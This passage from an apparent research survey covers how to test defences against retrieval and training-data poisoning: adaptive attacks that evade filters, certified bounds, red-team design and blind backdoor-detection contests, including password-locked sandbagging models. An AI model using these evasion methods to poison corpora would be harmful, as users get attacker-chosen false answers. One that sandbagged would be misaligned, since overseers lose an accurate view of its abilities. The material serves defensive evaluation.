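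The researchers also measured the share of poison at which the consistency score starts to favour poisoned passages over genuine ones. They had expected 50%, when poison becomes the majority, but measured 21% on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS-MARCO. On the first two datasets, the score can therefore tolerate one poisoned passage in five, but not two. Even a single poisoned passage succeeded 13% of the time, so staying below the limit doesn't make the system safe.

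The limit seems to be a stable property of each corpus. Two separate halves of the Natural Questions targets gave 20.9% and 21.9%. But the researchers could not predict it. They proposed a formula based on how similar the passages in each group are to one another, and it incorrectly predicted a limit below 21% for MS-MARCO. An operator would therefore have to measure the limit on their own corpus.

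Even the adapted test favoured TriShieldRAG, because the researchers had labelled the planted passages as poisoned. The second layer therefore gave them a source score of 0.1, instead of the 0.5 it gives passages from unknown sources. This lowered their trust scores by 0.18, which would not happen in a real system unless the operator already knew which documents were malicious. However, the researchers never set up one of the first layer's three detectors, which might have caught some of the adapted passages. They also say that a more capable attacker would probably do better, so 62% is not the worst case.

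### Earlier defences that failed the same way

The same thing had happened to filters for training data years earlier. Koh and colleagues studied data sanitisation, in which a developer removes unusual-looking examples before training a classifier. They tested five common filters, which between them stopped every existing attack the researchers tried. They then designed new attacks to get past these filters. One filter removed examples far from their nearest neighbours, so they placed the poisoned examples close together. For filters that were harder to influence this way, they searched for the most damaging examples that those filters would still accept.

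With poison equal to 3% of the clean data, the new attacks raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24%, and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. These were simple linear classifiers, and the attacker knew the clean training data, so the figures don't carry over to language models. But a filter that looks for unusual items can miss poisoned items that resemble one another, a weakness much like the one in TriShieldRAG's consistency score.

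In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

### Weak adaptive tests

Researchers can call a test adaptive and still run a weak attack, often because they rely on a poor stand-in model. An attacker who can't inspect the target system may train a model to imitate it, develop the poison on the imitation and hope it also works on the target. If the imitation is bad, the attack fails for that reason, and the target looks safer than it is. Li and colleagues avoided stand-ins partly because of this problem and partly because good ones for large retrievers take a lot of resources to train. They warn that their near-zero transfer results don't rule out attacks developed on a faithful imitation. A team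 that tested Contriever only with poison made for other retrievers would report an ASR below 1% for a system that an attacker with full access can defeat about nine times in ten.

Full access doesn't guarantee a strong test either. In the same experiments, the GTE retriever had an ASR of 0% on every dataset, even when the attacker had full access to it. Li and colleagues treat full access as the worst case, but they used one search algorithm, with 50 tokens per document. A different algorithm or a longer document might succeed.

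The amount of searching matters too. Suppose one candidate passage in a thousand would get past a filter. A researcher who tries 50 candidates has a 5% chance of finding one that works, while an attacker who tries 5,000 has a 99% chance. The search method can also fail. Koh and colleagues could not solve their attack problem exactly, so they approximated it in three ways. One was too slow for large datasets and sometimes got stuck on a mediocre attack. If they had tried only that one, they might have overestimated some of the filters.

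The people who run an adaptive attack are often the ones who built the defence. They know the defence well, which helps them attack it, but they also have an interest in seeing the attack fail. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) test a filter they built. It uses a separate language model, the encoder, to measure how adding each retrieved passage to the question changes the encoder's internal state. It then discards passages whose effect differs from that of the majority. The researchers designed three adaptive attacks, each aimed at a different part of the filter. On HotpotQA, the ASR rose from 8% to at most 11%.

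The researchers describe these attackers as having full knowledge of the filter, but the attackers could not use the encoder or see which passages the filter removed. The default encoder is BGE-M3, a public model named in the paper, so any reader could download it and test passages against it. Each attack also targeted only one part of the filter, and a real attacker could try to evade every part at once. The researchers acknowledge that defending against an attacker who can query the encoder is an open problem.

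An attacker may not need to adapt to RAGSentinel. The main tests included one poisoned passage among the ten retrieved, but the usual PoisonedRAG attack plants five. When the researchers planted four or five, the system gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer more often than the correct one.

Researchers who attack their own defence can still produce good evidence, and Mohanty and colleagues did. They also checked that every adapted passage got past the first layer before they measured any ASR, which ruled out one way for the attack to fail by accident. But a successful attack is much more informative than a failed one. If an attack in 𝒜(*B*) has an ASR of 11%, the worst-case ASR for that budget is at least 11%, but the test doesn't show how much higher it might be. Testing more questions gives a more precise rate for that attack, but a better attack could still have any rate up to 100%.

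### Defences with a proven bound

A few defences come with a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known one for retrieval systems, RobustRAG, which is designed to limit the effect of a few bad passages. The language model answers the question from each passage separately, so a poisoned passage can corrupt only its own answer. The system then combines the answers.

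The proof is simplest for multiple-choice questions, where the system takes a vote. Suppose it retrieves *k* passages and the attacker can plant *m* of them, pushing out the *m* lowest-ranked genuine ones. The other *k* − *m* genuine passages still vote as before. If *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> are their votes for the leading answer and the runner-up, the attacker can't change the result when

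$$v_1 - v_2 > m$$

Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and the attacker plants one. If the nine genuine passages split six to three, the leading answer is safe whatever the planted passage contains. If they split five to four, the planted passage could produce a tie, so the proof fails for that question.

For short written answers, one version of RobustRAG counts how many of the separate answers contain each keyword and keeps the common keywords. Xiang and colleagues then check every set of keywords that an attacker could cause the system to keep, and certify the question if the final answer is correct for every set. Another version combines the model's predictions one word at a time.

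| Questions | Correct without an attack | Certified with one planted passage in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (RealtimeQA) | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| Short answers (RealtimeQA) | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Short answers (Natural Questions) | 53–62% | 26–36% |

The ranges cover two language models and, for short answers, both versions of the defence. Each figure comes from 100 questions.

A certified accuracy of 26% means the researchers proved that an attacker can't push accuracy below 26%. The other 74% of questions include some that the system gets wrong even without an attack and some whose answers the researchers couldn't prove safe, so an attacker can't necessarily defeat all of them. In the same setup, accuracy was 62% and 64% under the two real attacks they ran. The worst-case accuracy on those questions is therefore between 26%, the limit from the proof, and 62%, the limit from the more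 damaging attack. Most defences have no such proof, so only the upper limit is known.

The bound depends on the number of planted passages that reach the language model. RobustRAG does not limit that number, and certified accuracy falls to zero when five of the ten passages are malicious. Xiang and colleagues argue that one malicious passage in ten is realistic for web search, where an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. This is less plausible for a small private corpus or an obscure subject.

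RobustRAG also can't protect a question when the retriever finds fewer useful passages than malicious ones. Because the model reads each passage separately, RobustRAG doesn't suit questions that require combining facts from several passages. Quan and colleagues tested it with one poisoned passage in ten, and its ASR was 3–13% on MS-MARCO, 6–18% on Natural Questions and 19–40% on HotpotQA, which has many such questions. The proof covers only the questions that researchers have certified, so these results don't contradict it.

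An operator can't certify the response to a live question, because certification requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be clean. The certificate also depends on how responses are scored. Xiang and colleagues score short answers by string matching, so a certified response could in principle contain the right answer and still present a false one as correct.

Some proofs depend on more than the number of planted passages. Quan and colleagues also call their filter certifiable, and they prove that it removes all the poison if two main conditions hold. Poisoned passages must be a minority of those retrieved, and their effects on the encoder must differ enough from those of genuine passages. An adaptive attacker would try to write passages that break the second condition, and the proof doesn't rule this out. RobustRAG's proof assumes nothing about what the planted passages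 contain, so rewriting them can't invalidate it.

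## Evaluation designs that can test a claim of neutralisation

Most defences have no proof like RobustRAG's, so the evidence for them has to come from experiments. But no experiment could refute a claim as vague as "this filter neutralises poisoning", because whenever an attack got through, the filter's developers could reply that it was unrealistic, used too many documents or targeted the wrong kind of system. To be testable, a claim has to specify in advance which attacks it covers, how many documents they can use and which kinds of system they target.

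### Stating the claim

Suppose a company lets outsiders add documents to the corpus of its RAG system and wants to know whether a filter makes this safe. An invented claim for the filter might have these parts:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker | An outside contributor who knows how the filter works |
| Budget | Five planted passages per question, 500 trial submissions per passage and 200 hours of work |
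| Victims | The company's retriever with any of three named language models, on a corpus of at least 100,000 passages |
| Harm | The answer endorses the attacker's false claim |
| Maximum ASR | 1% of targeted questions |
| Maximum cost to clean use | The filter removes 1% of clean passages, and correct answers fall by 2 percentage points |

If an attacker who keeps to these terms succeeds on 5% of questions, the claim is false. The company should base the maximum ASR on how many successes it can tolerate. At an ASR of 1%, an attacker with 25 independent tries would still have a 22% chance of at least one success.

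The limits on ASR and on clean use should be separate. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA, combined them into one score for defences that try to remove backdoors from models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, define this score, called fidelity, as

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

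A fidelity of 0.9 could mean that a defence cut the ASR by 90% without reducing the model's accuracy, or that it cut the ASR to zero but lost a tenth of that accuracy. On one TrojAI leaderboard for language models, the entry with the highest fidelity still had an average ASR of 66%. Among the teams' best entries, the one with the lowest ASR (41%) scored 25% on a knowledge test with four options per question, which is no better than guessing.

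### Three strengths of claim

Developers can make a weaker or stronger claim about the same filter, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| It stops this attack | The published poison fails on enough random targets, and the undefended and clean baselines are known | The same poison exceeds the maximum ASR on new targets |
| It stops this family of attacks | Poison sets by several groups fail, including one withheld until the filter is final, across a range of victims, corpora and budgets | Any attack in the family exceeds the maximum |
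| It neutralises the threat | Skilled attackers who know the filter also fail, even on the most vulnerable targets, or a proof covers the whole budget | Any attack within the budget exceeds the maximum |

Researchers should define an attack family by what its attacks do, such as planting passages that assert a false answer to a factual question. If they defined it as everything PoisonedRAG's code can produce, every attack in the family would contain the copied question, and a filter that looked for copied questions would pass the test.

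A defence that works on one collection of attacks often fails on a similar one. TrojAI ran in rounds, each with a new collection of models. In the image-classification rounds, one team's detectors did well on the third round's models but poorly on those from the second and fourth.

### Targets and sample sizes

To show with 95% confidence that an ASR is below 1%, researchers need 299 independent targets with no successful attacks, or 473 with at most one. Larger tests are fairer to good defences because they allow for a few successful attacks.

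| Successes allowed | Targets needed | Chance of passing if the true ASR is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | over 99% |

A filter with a true ASR of 0.5% satisfies the company's claim but would fail the smallest test 78% of the time. A test with 473 targets is reasonable if the developers expect the filter to have an ASR well below 1%.

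Researchers have to fix the number of targets before they start. Suppose they plan to test 299 but extend the test to 473 if they see one success. A filter with a true ASR of exactly 1% would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

For the company's filter, the researchers could collect 6,000 questions that attackers might plausibly target, including requests for recommendations and factual questions. They would draw 473 at random and another 473 from the tenth of the collection with the fewest genuine passages on the subject, since these are probably the easiest to attack. The filter would have to pass the test on each group separately. Each target question would need separately written poison to keep the trials close to independent. The researchers would use 200 other questions only for development.

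### Poison that the developers haven't seen

The test needs poison from several sources. The developers could study two sets, one generated with PoisonedRAG's published code and one written by another group without the copied question. A third group would write a sealed set without seeing the filter or the other poison, and nobody would open it until the developers had frozen the filter's code and thresholds.

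Withholding part of an existing set of poison is not enough to test a claim of neutralisation. Kumar and Sahaym trained their detector on poison from half of their templates and tested it on poison from the other half. Its AUROC was at least 0.999 on each of the three corpora they tested this way. They later made poison for the medical corpus by changing only the target fact in genuine passages and matching the lengths to the corpus. The detector missed all of it, and the retriever still fetched 96% of the poisoned passages.

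TrojAI's hidden test models had a similar weakness, because the organisers chose them by the same rules as the models they released. In one round, four detectors perfectly separated clean language models from poisoned ones in a test set of 12 models, where every backdoor had an ASR above 95%. The organisers then tried the detectors on models they had left out of the official test, which had less reliable backdoors. Performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to about chance. In an earlier round with question-answering models, however, testing on less reliable backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUROC by less than 0.05.

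The researchers would also edit the poisoned passages to test whether the filter relies on cues left by how they were constructed, and each edit needs a control edit. For example, they could delete the copied question from one version of a passage and an equally long harmless phrase from another. If both versions got past the filter, it was probably reacting to something other than the question, such as length. Making the same edits to genuine passages would show whether the edits themselves cause false alarms.

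Evaluators following Kumar and Sahaym would count an edited passage as a successful evasion only if the retriever still fetched it and its false claim was intact.

### Thresholds and test conditions

Developers should set a filter's threshold using only clean passages, then check it on different clean passages. In Kumar and Sahaym's experiments, a re-implemented filter called DRS was set to flag 1% of clean passages but flagged 10% on average across four corpora. Small samples make such errors more likely. In the same experiments, the perplexity filter's threshold was the 99th percentile of perplexity across at most 200 passages, so it depended on about two of them. With 10,000 independent passages, the standard error of a 1% false-positive rate is only 0.1 percentage points.

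Next, the researchers would look for the conditions in which the filter does worst. For each of the 200 development questions, they could plant one, two or five passages in a corpus of 100,000 passages, one of 1 million passages and the full corpus, and test each of the three language models, for a total of 27 combinations. They would run the final test in the combination with the highest defended ASR, using new questions so that choosing the worst combination wouldn't bias the result.

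The final test would run every question with and without poison, and with the filter on and off in each case. Measuring how much the filter lowers accuracy when there is no poison takes more clean questions. Suppose the filter changes whether the answer is correct on 5% of questions, half for the better and half for the worse. About 770 questions would then give an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the filter lowers accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, and 1,000 would give an 88% chance.

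### The attack team

Once the filter is frozen, a separate team would attack it within the stated budget. The team would receive the filter's documentation and could submit trial passages. It would develop its method on the 200 development questions, then write poison for the final targets. Ideally, part of its pay would depend on getting poison past the filter.

Kumar and Sahaym show how much trial submissions can help an attacker. They attacked their own detector with up to 500 queries per passage, learning only whether each version got through. The detector missed 98% of the resulting passages, compared with 3% of PoisonedRAG's published passages without the copied question.

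If the company's attack team fails on all 473 random targets, the 95% upper bound on its method's ASR is about 0.6%. This bound applies to other questions of the same kind but not to other attack methods, because the researchers sampled only questions.

Researchers would have to sample teams to estimate how often other teams would succeed. If three independent teams all fail, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar teams that would succeed is 63%. If ten teams all fail, it is 26%, and lowering it to 5% would take 59 failures with no successes. The bound would apply only to teams with similar skill, time and access.

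Researchers can also give the team a positive control, a filter with a weakness that only the organisers know about. If the team can't find that weakness within the same budget, its failure to break the company's filter is little evidence that the filter works. The team should publish what it tried, so that others can look for attacks it missed.

### Two filters with invented results

The numbers below are invented. They show successes out of 473 for two filters, with at most one allowed in each test.

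| Test | No filter | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published poison, random targets | 402 | 0 | 0 |
| Published poison, vulnerable targets | 431 | 1 | 0 |
| Sealed poison, random targets | 317 | 96 | 0 |
| Sealed poison, vulnerable targets | 364 | 171 | 1 |
| Attack team's poison, random targets | 298 (A), 305 (B) | 275 | 0 |
| Attack team's poison, vulnerable targets | 352 (A), 349 (B) | 340 | 1 |
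| Clean passages removed | – | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fall in correct answers to 1,000 clean questions | – | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |

Filter A cut the ASR from 85% to 0% with the published poison, but it let through 20% of attacks on random targets with the sealed poison and 58% with the attack team's. It might be detecting the copied question. A paper that tested only the published poison could accurately report the drop to 0%, and with 473 random targets the upper bound on the ASR for that poison would be well below 1%. The filter's developers can still claim that it stops the published attack.

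Filter B passed every test, but it might rely on something that the attacker's budget doesn't cover, such as confirmation from a publisher whose account the attacker would have to hijack. The company would then have good evidence about outside contributors but none about an employee with access to that account. If another team later got past Filter B within the stated budget on more than 1% of questions, the claim would be false despite these results.

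Requiring a filter to pass all six attack tests makes a good filter more likely to fail by chance, without making it easier for a bad one to pass by luck. If the results were independent, a filter with a true ASR of 0.1% in every test would pass all six only about 60% of the time. Using 628 targets and allowing two successful attacks in each test would raise this to about 85%.

### When each trial is a training run

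To test a filter for training data, researchers have to train a model on the data that the filter leaves and see whether the attack works. Asking the trained model thousands of questions gives a precise ASR for that model, but that model is only one trial of the filter. Different random seeds can give different results, as they did for the poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained. Researchers could count a training run as a success for the attack if the trigger works on more than 1% of prompts. If the attack succeeds in none of the runs, the 95% upper bound on its chance of succeeding in a run is 26% after ten runs and 14% after 20.

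Planting several backdoors in each training run makes better use of compute. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) carried out ten unrelated experiments, including one on backdoors, in a single training run, altering 1.8% of the training text in total. The run reproduced the findings of five earlier studies, and the experiments had little effect on the model's overall performance. To check whether the experiments interfered with one another, Bordt and Pawelczyk developed a test that further trains an existing model before the main run, and found negligible interactions.

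*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) also found that three triggers worked about as well together as separately. But neither result shows that backdoors remain independent once a defence is applied.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found strong interactions of this kind in models containing up to eight backdoors. They trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the trigger that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French, as did removing the triggers that controlled capital letters. Removing a trigger for the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French backdoor almost unchanged. Further training on clean text alone did not suppress the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the effect.

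If a defence stops all eight backdoors in each of ten runs, the upper bound on the ASR could be from 3.7% to 26%, depending on how strongly the backdoors interact. Researchers need some runs with only one backdoor, both with and without the defence, to see whether the other seven change the result.

A team can repeat an experiment more times with smaller models. The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the amount of training text. If the text grows in proportion to the parameters, one run with 2 billion parameters takes as much computing as 16 runs with 500 million. A team could do 20 runs at 500 million parameters, five at 1 billion and two at 2 billion with less than a quarter of the computing needed for 20 runs at 2 billion. If the ASR with the defence on rose with model size, the team would have reason not to apply its results to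 larger models.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) proposes a cycle of attack and defence. Researchers freeze a defence and give attackers more and more access until an attack succeeds. The attackers might start by inserting large amounts of poison, then be allowed to practise against the defence, and finally to examine the model partway through training. The researchers then freeze the attack and improve the defence. The cycle would show how much access an attacker needs. But the improved defence would be fitted to known attacks, so a fair final test would need poison from people who had not taken part.

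### Blind tests and their results

In most tests, the defenders know that the data or model contains poison, which a real operator usually doesn't know. If every case is poisoned, a method that always raises the alarm looks excellent. In a blind test, the defenders receive a mixture of clean and poisoned cases and decide which is which. To show with 95% confidence that a method wrongly flags fewer than 5% of clean cases, researchers need 59 clean cases with no false alarms.

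TrojAI ran the largest such contest. Its organisers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Teams submitted detectors, which the organisers ran on hidden test models. Because a team could submit about every 12 hours and might learn to fit the test set, the organisers kept a second hidden set as a check. They examined three teams' detectors from one image-classification round. The detectors often did better on the released models than on the hidden ones, a sign of overfitting. But they did not do much better on the test set than on the second hidden set, so repeated submissions had probably not led teams to fit the test set.

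Clean cases should include harmless oddities, as they did in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means deliberately hiding an ability during a test. The paper's red team produced five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. This is a kind of backdoor, although the red team trained it in directly instead of hiding poison in someone else's data. The other three were benign but could have distracting habits, such as using double negatives.

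A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without training the models. It classified one model out of five correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three benign models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two out of five right. Random guessing would average 2.5. Taylor and colleagues caution that a single blue team and ten models, including five from a practice game, can't provide statistical guarantees. But a contest without benign models would not have revealed the blue team's false alarms.

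Their scoring rules also made it harder to win by guessing. The blue team had to give every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every benign model at most 50%, and a referee had to find the team's evidence clear enough.

*Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) uses a simpler design, which gives the blue team two models, one with a hidden harmful behaviour. A team that guessed which model had the behaviour would be right half the time, and right on five pairs in a row only about 3% of the time.

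Clean models in a blind test also need the same amount of training as the poisoned ones. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, trained a few hundred models with backdoors and compared them with models fine-tuned on clean data. The poisoned models' accuracy on a test of truthfulness ranged from 7.5 points below these controls to 10 points above. Many had also become easier to jailbreak with words other than the trigger. A detector could therefore identify a poisoned model from side effects that a more careful attacker would avoid.

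Noticing that something is wrong with a model is also easier than finding the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues' best method recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, while two others never did. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* likewise found that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoors. Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do, since they think the search is otherwise hopeless. Evaluators should state how much the defenders in a blind test know, because a method that works with this information may fail without it.

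### What to keep when money is short

For a RAG filter, computing is a small part of the cost. Kumar and Sahaym produced their main results in 36 processor-hours on a desktop computer without a graphics card, although they measured retrieval and filtering, which is much cheaper than generating answers. The company's full test would need about 15,000 answers. If each cost one cent to generate and judge, the total would be $150. Two hundred hours of an attack team's time at $100 an hour would cost $20,000. (These prices are invented.)

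Cutting the number of targets therefore saves almost nothing. A company with little money should run a shorter attack rather than none, even if it is only two days' work by somebody outside the development team. Mohanty and colleagues defeated TriShieldRAG just by reformatting the passages. Finding a serious weakness doesn't take many targets either. An attack that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries.

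The company should also keep the sealed poison set and the undefended and clean baselines. It can drop most of the 27 combinations of budget, corpus and model if it narrows the claim to the setup it tested. For example, it could claim that the filter works with one language model on its own corpus, and retest before changing either.

When testing training-data defences, the training runs usually take the most compute. Researchers can first run a filter on many kinds of poison without training anything, then train small models on the filtered datasets that still contain the most poison. If they have to cut runs, they should keep the undefended baseline.
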